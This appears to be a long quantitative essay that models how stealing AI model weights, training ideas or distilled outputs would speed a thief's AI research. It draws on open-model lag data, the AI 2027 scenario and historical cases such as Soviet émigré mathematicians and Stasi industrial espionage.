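| 6 months | 3.9-fold | 4.5-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 1 year | 4.8-fold | 6.5-fold | 7.1-fold |
| 2 years | 4.2-fold | 8.1-fold | 9.8-fold |
| 3 years | 3.0-fold | 8.0-fold | 11-fold |
| 5 years | 1.6-fold | 6.5-fold | 12-fold |
| 10 years | 1.0-fold | 3.4-fold | 12-fold |

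The three cases are hard to tell apart in the first six months. After five years, the thief whose copies double each year still has most of its gain, although its own labor has been growing faster than the number of copies.

The world's stock of AI chips is growing faster still, by about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If a thief could match these rates, m would be greater than n and the formula would give a gain that rises forever. But such a thief would have bought the chips anyway and used them to run other models, so the calculated gain would include labor that the thief could have had without the theft.

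The model's copies may also run out of useful things to improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that end because AI helps with only one part of the software. If a system has two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI speeds up only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. With such limits, the thief would keep its extra labor but get less and less from it.

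### How a stolen model ages

For k to stay constant, the stolen model must also stay equally far ahead of whatever the thief would otherwise be running. But a copied file does not improve by itself, while the thief's own models and open-weight models keep getting better.

Open models are currently a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an Artificial Analysis index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be strictly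 higher.

The lag also depends on the skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models trailed by four to seven months on its cybersecurity tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry gives a similar figure for a newer open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Nobody seems to have measured the lag for AI research itself.

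These figures are probably too low for this purpose. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference may come from outside companies hosting the open models badly. Epoch AI suggests that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests, and adds that leading labs don't always release their best models.

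A frozen stolen model can put the thief at most L years ahead of its no-theft path, where L is the number of years the thief would otherwise have needed to train or download a model that does as much research on the same chips. At any moment after the theft, the thief has no more research labor than it would have had L years later without the theft, and it started with only the idea stock it had at the date of the theft. The limit therefore holds whatever k, λ and β are. It assumes that the thief's staff and chips do not shrink and that the thief neither improves the stolen model nor uses it to build a better one.

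This ceiling is much lower than the earlier estimates of the time advance. A lasting tenfold step moves the illustrative thief forward by 2.7 years, but only if it would otherwise have gone years without a comparable model. If an equally good open model arrives after six months, the advance is at most six months. For a thief whose software improves 2.5-fold a year, that raises A by at most 1.6-fold, compared with 12-fold for the lasting step. The results differ because a thief that can download much better models every few months has research labor that grows far faster than its staff, even without a theft.

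### Falling costs and further training

An open model that matches the stolen one may also be cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year on average. The cost fell by 66% a quarter when a level of performance was new and by 32% a quarter after two years. At the initial pace, the cost drops to about 12% of its starting level in six months. Cheaper chips and better software would also reduce the cost of running the thief's frozen model, but newer training methods that produce smaller and more efficient models would not.

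Prices are an imperfect guide to running costs because they include profit margins. Roodman and Bye think companies may charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors reach it. A thief that runs its own copies doesn't pay that premium, so the stolen model's running costs may compare better with those of newer models than the price trend implies.

Other measures show a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses more than 21,000 posted prices to build a quality-adjusted price index, which fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes that rate by 0.49 log points a year. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) used more text per task as the text got cheaper. The price per task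 matters more to a thief that wants research done, and by that measure a stolen model might stay competitive for longer.

AISI's tests suggest that models become outdated faster, at least in cybersecurity. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open GLM-5.2, released about four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. Tasks that a model always solves are also the easiest for a cheaper model to take over, so the figures are little evidence about the research problems that would motivate someone to steal a better model.

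A thief can keep a stolen model from falling behind as quickly by training it further. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models at its release, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Moonshot therefore gained on the leaders in a few months without starting from scratch. Moonshot knew its own model well, and a thief might do worse with someone else's. But the example suggests that, for a capable laboratory, it is pessimistic to assume the model stays strictly frozen, and the ceiling of L years applies only if it does.

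### Repeated theft

The other way to keep a stolen model from ageing is to steal its successor. If each theft multiplies the thief's labor by k and the multiple lasts, each one eventually adds (λ/β) ln k to the logarithm of A. One theft every τ years therefore raises average growth by

(λ/β)(ln k)/τ

for as long as the thefts continue. This is the same as raising the growth rate of research labor from n to n + (ln k)/τ.

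If the illustrative thief doubles its labor through theft every year, average growth in A rises from 0.92 to 1.67 log points a year, or from 2.5-fold to 5.3-fold. Once the pattern has settled, growth is about 2.5 log points a year just after each theft and falls to about 1.3 before the next, still above trend. To an outsider, the thief would seem to have found a permanently faster way of doing research, but growth returns to 0.92 when the thefts stop. A long series of level effects similarly kept American growth above its long-run rate.

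Each newly stolen model replaces the last one, so k measures only the improvement between them. If the developer's models double the labor available from a given set of chips each year, a thief who steals a model every year gets a k of 2 each time, and one who steals every six months gets a k of 1.41. Both schedules add 0.75 log points to average growth. More frequent thefts keep the thief closer to the developer's latest model, but the added growth comes from the developer's progress and cannot exceed it for long.

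A thief with access to good open models gets most of that progress anyway, a few months late. For such a thief, repeated theft mainly keeps the first gain from fading. The thief stays up to L years ahead of where it would have been with open models alone, but its long-run growth is no faster.

AI 2027 is a scenario in which China steals the weights of one American model but not those of its successors. In a discussion of the scenario, one of its authors called that choice a toss-up and gave the two reasons that had seemed most compelling. After a first theft, the developer and the American government could quickly make another one harder and slower to prepare. China was also only two or three months behind through 2027, so a second theft would not have been worth the much greater effort.

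A reader who had commented on a draft of the scenario disagreed, saying that China would probably have stolen a later model's weights too. The reader had become less optimistic about the security measure that prevents this in the story, and considered a single theft plausible but less likely. The reader also pointed out that the scenario has only three main models before the developer's security becomes very good in December 2027, so two thefts would take most of them.

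The author's second reason fits the ceiling derived above, since a thief three months behind can gain at most three months from a frozen model. But three months are worth more when research is faster. A improves 1.26-fold in three months if it grows 2.5-fold a year, and 3.2-fold if it grows 100-fold a year. If AI speeds up the developer's research as much as the scenario supposes, the case for a second theft gets stronger even though the lag in months stays the same. However, with only three models to steal, the series of thefts would end too soon to look like a lasting rise in growth.

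## Stolen researchers, stolen ideas and the gap to the developer

So far the theft has changed only the thief's research labor, S. But a thief may also get training code, experimental results and notes on what failed, which raise its idea stock, A, directly. Stolen ideas help most on the first day, while stolen labor takes months or years to have its full effect.

### What a thief can take

A thief can take the weights, algorithms, tacit knowledge and chips that Lohn distinguishes. Developers also accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. These things affect the growth model differently:

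| What the thief takes | Effect on ideas (A) | Effect on research labor (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Small | Large and immediate, if the thief has the chips |
| Algorithms and know-how | Large, if the thief's staff can use them | Delayed, until the thief trains a better model |
| Model outputs used as training data | Moderate | Moderate, if the resulting model does research |
| Chips | None | More copies and more experiments |

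Weights let the thief run a model but do not reveal how the developer made it, so they help much less with training its successor. A training recipe, by contrast, raises A at once, but the thief must pay for a large training run to get a research-automating model from it.

An algorithm may be simple enough to explain in a conversation and still be hard to use well. Lohn gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on computer chips. These machines are hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience that engineers have mostly not written down. Lohn warns that companies are now writing down more such knowledge so that AI agents can use it, which also makes it easier to steal.

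### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's responses, doesn't require access to the other model's weights. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the responses as a kind of synthetic data.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank report that calls for stronger measures against the practice, describes four uses of a stronger model's outputs. A company can train a weaker model on new examples from the stronger model or on its step-by-step reasoning. Both let the company reach a given capability with less of its own compute, so they raise A. The company can also use the stronger model to clean training data or grade the weaker model's answers, which is closer to borrowing labor that runs on someone else's chips.

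Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). A third of that would be 8 to 21 times the data DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune its R1 model on worked solutions.

It is much less clear how much capability a model gains from all this text. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills, argues that the data mostly give a model a starting point, and that the big gains come later, when the model is trained on problems with checkable answers. CNAS agrees that this later training matters, but points out that a model with a better start solves more of the problems and so learns more from them.

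CNAS and the Zyphra author also disagree about why China has a relatively small industry for producing expert training data. CNAS takes this as a sign that Chinese companies may depend on distillation. The Zyphra author suspects that the companies distill because it is cheaper and less trouble than managing human experts, and says that China has plenty of experts who could do the work. If so, blocking distillation would raise Chinese companies' costs more than it would slow their progress.

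A direct test of distillation's effect would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outside analysts cannot get. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well on coding tests and worse on abstract puzzles, but this pattern could come from distillation or from what their developers chose to work on.

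Distillation is more like a continuing leak than a single theft. While MiniMax was distilling one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic released a newer one, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. How much a company can learn from distillation also depends on its compute, because it has to train its own model on the outputs.

### Combining stolen ideas and stolen labor

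Suppose the theft multiplies the thief's idea stock by m and its research labor by k, and that k lasts because the stolen labor grows with the thief's own. As before, A^β is a running total of past research. The stolen ideas multiply the total at the time of the theft by m^β, and the stolen labor multiplies everything added later by k^λ. If the thief starts on its balanced path with idea stock A0, then

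A^β = A0^β [m^β + k^λ (e^(λnt) − 1)]

Without the theft, the total would have been A0^β e^(λnt). Dividing by this gives the gain over the no-theft path Ā:

(A/Ā)^β = k^λ + (m^β − k^λ) e^(−λnt)

The right-hand side is m^β at the moment of the theft and approaches k^λ over time, so the stolen ideas determine the thief's initial position, while labor determines its position in the long run.

If the thief steals only ideas, k is 1 and the right-hand side is 1 + (m^β − 1)e^(−λnt). The excess over 1 halves every (ln 2)/(λn) years, which is about 10 months for the illustrative thief, with λ = 1 and n = 0.86.

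The thief keeps the stolen ideas, but their value fades because the thief would eventually have made equivalent progress itself, and because its staff now face harder problems than a workforce of their size normally would. Growth just after the theft is k^λ/m^β times its trend. If the illustrative thief triples its idea stock and gains no labor, its growth falls from 0.92 to 0.33 log points a year.

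The table shows the gain in A over the no-theft path for that thief, with β = 0.93:

| Time since the theft | Ideas only (m = 3) | Labor only (k = 3) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 3.0-fold | None | 3.0-fold |
| 6 months | 2.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 1 year | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 2 years | 1.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Long run | None | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold |

A thief that steals both labor and ideas has hardly any burst of growth. Just after the theft, it grows only 8% faster than trend, compared with 200% faster for a thief that steals only labor. This is because tripled labor supports a path 3.3 times as high, and the stolen ideas have already taken the thief most of the way there. If the stolen ideas had raised the thief's level by a factor of m = 3.3 instead of 3, its growth would have stayed on trend.

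So a burst of progress is a poor measure of how much a theft helped. In the months afterward, the thief with only stolen labor improves fastest because it still has the most catching up to do. In practice, the jump in A would also take time to improve the thief's models, because the thief has to train new models to use most of the ideas.

### The gap between thief and developer

The developer continues to do research after the theft. Suppose that both keep their later ideas private, that their research labor grows at the same rate, and that β, λ and δ are the same for both. The ideas each had at the start gradually become a negligible part of its total, so in the long run

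thief's A / developer's A = (thief's S / developer's S)^(λ/β)

If the thief has a tenth of the developer's labor, counting people and AI on both sides, its stock of ideas ends up about one-twelfth the size of the developer's. That puts the thief (ln 10)/0.86 ≈ 2.7 years behind.

Suppose this thief copies every idea the developer has but gains no labor. The gap in idea stock (A) closes on the first day and then reopens. After three months the thief is 2.7 months behind, because it adds new ideas at only a tenth of the developer's rate. The developer's idea stock is 2.2 times the thief's after a year and 4.2 times after two years. If the theft also permanently triples the thief's labor, the developer's stock eventually settles at 3.6 times the thief's, which puts the thief 1.4 years behind. The thief would need ten times its old labor to stay level with the developer.

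This supports part of Harjas's argument that a theft could erase America's lead. The developer regains its lead if it keeps its advantage in labor and protects its later ideas, but that takes time. A company that planned to use a six-month lead for safety work cannot do so in the months right after losing it.

### What happens when ideas leak

Real differences in resources can be tenfold or more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Compute is not research labor, and China has larger companies than these two. Still, a lag of 2.7 years would not be surprising if ideas stayed private.

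The observed lag is much shorter. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on its index of model capabilities by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. This lag reflects differences in both training compute and ideas, so the gap in ideas alone is probably smaller.

Leaks are an obvious explanation. Published papers, departing employees, distillation and espionage all carry ideas from the leader to the follower. A simple way to include them is to let the thief gain ideas each year equal to ℓ times the current gap in A. Let x be the developer's idea stock divided by the thief's. In the long run both stocks grow at the trend rate g*, so

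g* = g* (thief's S / developer's S)^λ x^β + ℓ(x − 1)

The first term on the right is the thief's own research, which is easier the further behind it is. The second term is what it learns from the developer. When ℓ is zero, the equation gives the private-ideas gap. Here are some solutions for a thief with a tenth of the developer's labor:

| Leak rate ℓ (per year) | Long-run gap in A | Lag | Lag if the thief's labor triples |
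|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12-fold | 2.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.1 | 5.6-fold | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.5 | 2.4-fold | 12 months | 8 months |
| 1 | 1.8-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

At a leak rate of 1, the lag is close to Epoch AI's average. Other combinations of labor and leaks would fit that average too, so the match doesn't prove that the leak rate is 1. But it shows that a follower with few resources can stay within months of the leader if enough ideas reach it. Only about 17% of the follower's progress would then come from its own research.

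Leaks also make a theft less valuable. Tripling the thief's labor cuts its lag by 15 months when ideas are private, but by only two months when the leak rate is 1. Stolen ideas also lose their value sooner, because more of them would have reached the thief anyway.

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but too little compute, and that they stay close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in this explanation. If the explanation is right, though, the current lag is weak evidence of how fast they would progress alone. For the same reason, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) asks how the gap would change if American companies slowed down.

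In the leak model, if the developer stops research completely when the thief is seven months behind and the leak rate is 1, the thief needs about 15 months to catch up. It takes that long because the leaks shrink as the thief runs out of things to copy. If the leaks stop on the same day as the research, the thief needs almost two years. Both figures are rough and assume that the thief's own labor keeps growing 2.4-fold a year.

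### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, speeds up its research with a series of models, starting with Agent-1. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2 for DeepCent, another invented company, which leads China's national AI project.

The scenario uses a progress multiplier to measure AI's effect on research. A multiplier of 3 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier already accounts for the time that experiments take, so a ratio of two multipliers gives k as research output, with λ = 1.

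| | Before or at the theft | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of world AI compute | 12% (mid-2026) | 10% |
| OpenBrain's compute relative to DeepCent's | 2 times (February 2027) | 2 times |
| OpenBrain's progress multiplier | 3 (January 2027) | 25 |
| DeepCent's progress multiplier | Not given | 10 |
| DeepCent's lag | 6 months (mid-2026) | 2 months |

The size of the initial step depends on how much DeepCent's own models were already speeding up its research, and the scenario does not give their multiplier just before the theft. If they made its research 1.5 times as fast, as OpenBrain's models did for OpenBrain in early 2026, then switching to Agent-2 would double DeepCent's research output, so k would be 2. The illustrative thief would gain 0.8 years from a lasting step of this size. But a thief six months behind could gain at most six months from a model that never improved.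 DeepCent's lag shrinks by four months, which is within that limit.

However, DeepCent falls further behind in software even as its lag in months shrinks, because research speeds up so much. At a multiplier of 1.5, six months contain nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from about 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, so DeepCent's final lag of two months contains between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress.

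The rise in DeepCent's own multiplier is also hard to explain as a one-time step. Agent-2 gave OpenBrain a multiplier of 3 in January, and DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 by August without stealing any more weights. DeepCent trains Agent-2 further, and a spy passes on algorithmic secrets until the summer, including the design of Agent-3. In the growth model, k keeps rising after the theft and stolen ideas keep adding to A. China also pools nearly all of its AI compute in DeepCent, which would have increased the company's research capacity even without a theft.

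OpenBrain's growth also departs from the simple model, which treats the growth of research labor as given, because in the scenario better models speed up the work on their successors. Under the simple model, DeepCent, with half of OpenBrain's labor and private ideas, should end up with an idea stock about half as large, growing at the same rate. In the scenario, it progresses at about half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute, so it falls further behind.

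The scenario agrees with the growth model on diminishing returns, though. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that a multiplier of 100 would not speed up progress 100-fold for long. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, AI would run into the same limits after 18 to 37 days. In the growth model, a thief with a constant workforce also moves along its old path at a higher speed.

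Russia is the scenario's example of stolen ideas without much research labor. Its spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but the secrets are of little use to Russia because it has no major AI project.

### How the scenario's authors see it now

For much of 2026, real progress was slower than in the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%.

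In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the minds of Lifland and colleagues much more. They derived a 1.7-fold acceleration from it, which in November put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The figure is not directly comparable with the scenario's multipliers, which cover only algorithms, not growth in compute.

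They think China could probably steal the training recipe for an automated researcher, and perhaps the weights, which fits the scenario fairly well. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies collect algorithmic secrets all the time, while stealing the weights is a difficult operation that may work only once. But a thief with only the recipe would have to train the model before getting any AI researchers from it. If the developer were improving as fast as OpenBrain does in 2027, the thief's model could be well out of date after even a few months of training.

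## What influxes of researchers and industrial espionage have done

Nobody has published a measurement of how much a stolen research-automating model helped a thief. There seems to be no public report that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading AI model, although a theft could have gone unnoticed or the victim could have kept quiet. The nearest thing in recent news is distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three American agencies warned in September that six Chinese companies had used it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

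Sudden influxes of researchers into a country and decades of industrial espionage by governments are rougher comparisons, because they involve people and documents rather than model weights. But they are relevant to the growth model, which assumes that new research labor adds to the labor already there and that the thief continues its own research after the theft.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

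For most of the twentieth century, Soviet and American mathematicians worked almost separately. Soviet authorities opened letters to and from abroad, and researchers needed special permission to publish in other countries. The two groups came to specialize in different subjects, with differential equations most popular in the Soviet Union and statistics and operations research most popular in the United States. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States.

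Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used this influx to study how newcomers affect researchers already there. They measured how closely each American mathematician's mix of fields before 1990 matched the Soviet mix, then checked whether output after 1992 changed more for those with a lot of overlap than for those with little. Mathematicians with little overlap make a reasonable comparison group because few émigrés entered their fields and Soviet results were of little use to them.

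The émigrés equaled only about 1% of the 29,392 active American mathematicians, but they had published far more per person. Measured by past papers, they added about 3% to American research labor, which corresponds to a k of 1.03. The addition was much larger in the ten fields where Soviet mathematics had been relatively strongest. In those fields, the émigrés soon published about 12% as many papers as the other established mathematicians in the country.

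American mathematicians in the overlapping fields published less. Someone whose mix of fields matched the Soviet mix perfectly would have published 0.13 fewer papers a year than someone whose mix was unrelated to it, or 2.2 fewer between 1992 and 2008. That is about a third of what the average American mathematician published in those years. Few people's output can have fallen that much, since even among the ten most prolific Americans the highest correlation with the Soviet mix was 0.63. The losses lasted, and if anything were larger 10 to 15 years after the influx. Mathematicians early in their careers became much more likely to stop publishing.

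Borjas and Doran also estimated how many papers a year Americans would have published without the influx, and compared this with the actual total. They did so in two ways, one covering the 1990s and one covering a longer period:

| Period | Predicted without the influx | Published by Americans | Published by émigrés | Actual total minus prediction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | −236 | 190 |
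| 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 433 | +284 | 167 |

Neither difference in total output is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran conclude that the newcomers' papers mostly replaced ones that Americans would otherwise have written. If the émigrés had crowded nobody out, the total for the 1990s should have been 371 papers above the prediction, but it was 236 below, and a gap of 607 is too large to blame on chance. However, that prediction extends earlier career patterns into the 1990s, and it was also about 350 papers too low for the Americans with the least overlap, so the influx is not the only thing it fails to account for. Over the longer period the shortfall is only 149 papers, which could easily be due to chance. The losses in the exposed fields are much better established than the claim that American mathematics as a whole gained nothing.

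### Crowding and the duplication parameter

It isn't clear that research labor rose, despite the apparent 3% increase, so output could have stayed nearly flat even if the duplication parameter λ isn't very low. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates at American mathematics departments that grant PhDs increased only from 6,008 to 6,147, and at the leading departments it fell. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American mathematics, and all of them refused. With almost no new positions, an émigré who got a research job usually took one that an American would have held. In the growth model, most of this crowding counts as a k close to 1, meaning little added labor, rather than a λ close to zero.

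Copies of a stolen model can displace the thief's existing research by taking chips away from experiments or from the thief's own models, rather than by competing for faculty positions.

Competition for jobs doesn't explain all of the losses. Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis for 26 countries, including some that received almost no émigrés. Mathematicians in overlapping fields tended to lose more in countries where many émigrés arrived, but also in countries where mathematicians published in the same international journals as everyone else. Competition over results, which is closer to what λ describes, can therefore hurt even without competition over jobs. The pattern is strong among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, but that is a small sample, and the pattern is considerably weaker among all 26. Journals also have limited space, so a count of papers may miss some growth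 in what mathematicians discovered. Citations rose slightly relative to the prediction, though again by no more than chance could explain.

Borjas and Doran also suggest that new results become part of a field only when its leading researchers spend time absorbing them. This limit would apply directly to a thief, because a laboratory with thousands of AI researchers could produce findings faster than its people could read them.

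### German Jewish chemists and American patents

American chemistry gained from an influx two generations earlier, when Jewish chemists fled Nazi Germany. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared patenting by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with their patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. Chemistry suits this kind of study because, as the Cato Institute's *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* explains, patents protect chemical inventions unusually well, so a larger share of them are patented than in most fields.

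Émigrés may have gone into fields that were about to grow in America anyway. To address this, Moser and colleagues also used the fields of all the chemists whom the Nazis dismissed, whether or not they reached the United States. The Nazis did not choose whom to dismiss based on the prospects of American chemistry, so a rise in these fields is harder to attribute to growth that would have happened without the émigrés. The researchers also found a substantial increase with this method.

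The newcomers drew new researchers into their fields but did not make established American inventors more productive. Similarly, Americans who wrote papers with Soviet émigrés produced no more highly cited work than before, though they avoided the decline that other Americans in the same fields suffered. Neither study gives much reason to raise k for the inspiration that a thief's staff might get from working with the stolen model.

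Chemistry probably differed from mathematics in large part because it had room to expand. Mathematics departments barely grew, while chemistry could take on new people even though, according to the Cato Institute, antisemitism made it hard for the refugees to find work. But the 31% overstates the gain for American chemistry as a whole if some of the new researchers in the émigrés' fields would otherwise have worked in the comparison fields.

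A stolen model might also bring in labor beyond what it supplies itself, for example if early success persuades investors or a government to buy the thief more chips. The step factor would then keep rising after the theft. The same effect makes it hard to estimate λ from the chemists, because the 31% reflects the work of everyone who followed them into their fields.

*German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (NBER, 2014) reports that patenting stayed high into the 1950s. A level effect would produce this result even without a lasting rise in the speed of research. Patents per year correspond roughly to dA/dt, the yearly addition to the idea stock, rather than to its growth rate. After the burst, an idea stock that is 31% higher and grows at its old percentage rate also gains 31% more each year than it otherwise would have. If the influx had permanently raised the growth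 rate, the gap in patenting would have kept widening.

### East German industrial espionage

The mathematicians and chemists brought their knowledge with them, so they added to ideas as well as labor. East Germany's spies in the West supplied almost only ideas. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* describes a database in which the Stasi, the East German security ministry, recorded what its foreign sources sent home. The database lists 189,725 pieces of information from 1970 to 1989 and the date each arrived.

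In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) related this flow of information to the gap in total factor productivity (how much an industry produces from given amounts of labor and capital) between East and West German industries. They compared industries that the spies reported on more with industries that the spies reported on less. An increase in information of one standard deviation (a typical difference in the data) narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to a summary by the American think tank ITIF (2022).

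Without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Espionage therefore left East German industry about 15% more productive, relative to West Germany, than it would otherwise have been. That is a useful gain, but it took two decades of continuous spying and amounted to about 0.7% a year if it built up evenly.

Most of the gain from espionage came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, so the amount of material stolen is a poor guide to its value. A single file of model weights could matter more than thousands of internal documents.

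The gains were also larger in industries that were already close to the West German level. This fits poorly with the simple leak model, in which a follower gains more ideas the further behind it is. It fits better with Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, since an industry near the frontier is more likely to have engineers who can use a stolen design. If the same pattern held among AI developers, a stolen model would help a thief more if it already had a strong research program.

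### When theft displaces the thief's own research

Espionage seems to have displaced some of East German industry's own research. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as saying that espionage appears to "eat up" investment in research and development, and reports that more espionage led to significantly fewer patent applications. The effect on patents may be larger than the effect on research, because a company that copies a foreign product has less to patent even if its researchers are just as busy. The 15% gain in productivity should already account for any losses from this displacement up to 1989, but not for later ones.

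Displacement is easy to add to the growth model. Suppose that after the theft the thief permanently employs a share d less of its own research labor than it otherwise would have. If the stolen model supplies M researcher equivalents and the thief started with S0, then

k = 1 − d + M/S0

A 20% cut in its own labor would lower k only from 21 to 20.8 for the 50-person thief with 1,000 stolen researcher equivalents. For the thief with 5,000 researchers, the same cut would lower k from 1.2 to 1, eliminating the whole gain.

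A thief that steals only ideas has more to lose, because it has no new labor to make up for the cut. If the theft multiplies its idea stock by m, the formula for combined thefts becomes

(A/Ā)^β = (1 − d)^λ + (m^β − (1 − d)^λ) e^(−λnt)

where Ā is the idea stock without the theft or the cut. The table applies this to the illustrative thief when the theft triples its idea stock:

| Cut in own research labor | Gain in A after 1 year | Time until the gain is gone | Idea stock in the long run |
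|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8-fold | Fades but never quite ends | Same as without the theft |
| 10% | 1.8-fold | 3.4 years | 11% lower |
| 20% | 1.7-fold | 2.7 years | 21% lower |
| 50% | 1.5-fold | 1.8 years | 53% lower |

A thief that cuts its own research loses almost nothing in the first year, which makes the cut tempting, but it later ends up worse off than if it had never stolen anything. It can delay this by stealing again, as East Germany did for two decades, but only while there is something new to steal. Meyersson describes espionage as a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader."

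The historian Kristie Macrakis, also quoted by OODA Loop, says that East Germany copied polyurethane and the IBM 360 mainframe computer. Its espionage fell short in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the country tried to make a one-megabit memory chip, which required a vastly larger effort. An AI company that relied on stolen models could run into similar trouble if it let its own training teams shrink and then had to train a leading model itself.

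### The German specialists of October 1946

The closest historical parallel to stealing research labor is the Soviet Union's removal of German scientists and engineers after the Second World War. *Serving Two Dictators* (Mick 2010) describes how Soviet authorities put some 2,300 specialists and their families on trains on the night of October 21–22, 1946. About 3,000 came in all between 1945 and 1947, to work on rockets, aircraft, optics and nuclear technology. The Western Allies took only a few hundred and relied more on German documents. In the growth model's terms, the Soviet Union put more weight on labor, relative to ideas, than the West did.

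In 1945, the Soviet engineer Boris Chertok and his colleagues tried to lure the leading German rocket specialists, with little success, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. Wernher von Braun and the main rocket team went to the United States instead.

The rocket group that did go to the Soviet Union was most useful for about three years. Its members were highly motivated at first and helped to reconstruct the German V-2. But Soviet managers reserved the building of rockets for their own engineers and gave the Germans no responsibility for carrying out their ideas. By 1947 and 1948, some of the rocket specialists were deliberately holding back. Many had hoped that hard work would get them sent home, but they gradually realized that useful people had to stay longer. After 1949, many of the leading scientists took on no new responsibilities, and in December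 of that year the director of one factory reported that its key experts had stopped doing creative work.

Historians cannot say how quickly Soviet rocketry would have advanced without the Germans, because there is no comparison group. The Germans' contribution also varied by field. The CIA judged that German scientists had considerably advanced Soviet work on heavy-water reactors, especially by improving methods for producing heavy water. Mick describes the contribution of most of the specialists less favorably, though some of the nuclear scientists had arrived in 1945 under different circumstances.

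The specialists' work also declined because Soviet authorities kept them apart from Soviet research, partly for secrecy, and their knowledge slowly went out of date. A frozen model's knowledge goes out of date in much the same way. If the stolen labor is worth twice the illustrative thief's own on the first day (so k starts at 3) and its value then halves every year, the gain in A peaks at about 1.6-fold after 10 months and falls to 1.18-fold after three years. If the labor kept its value, the gain would peak at 1.8-fold after 14 months.

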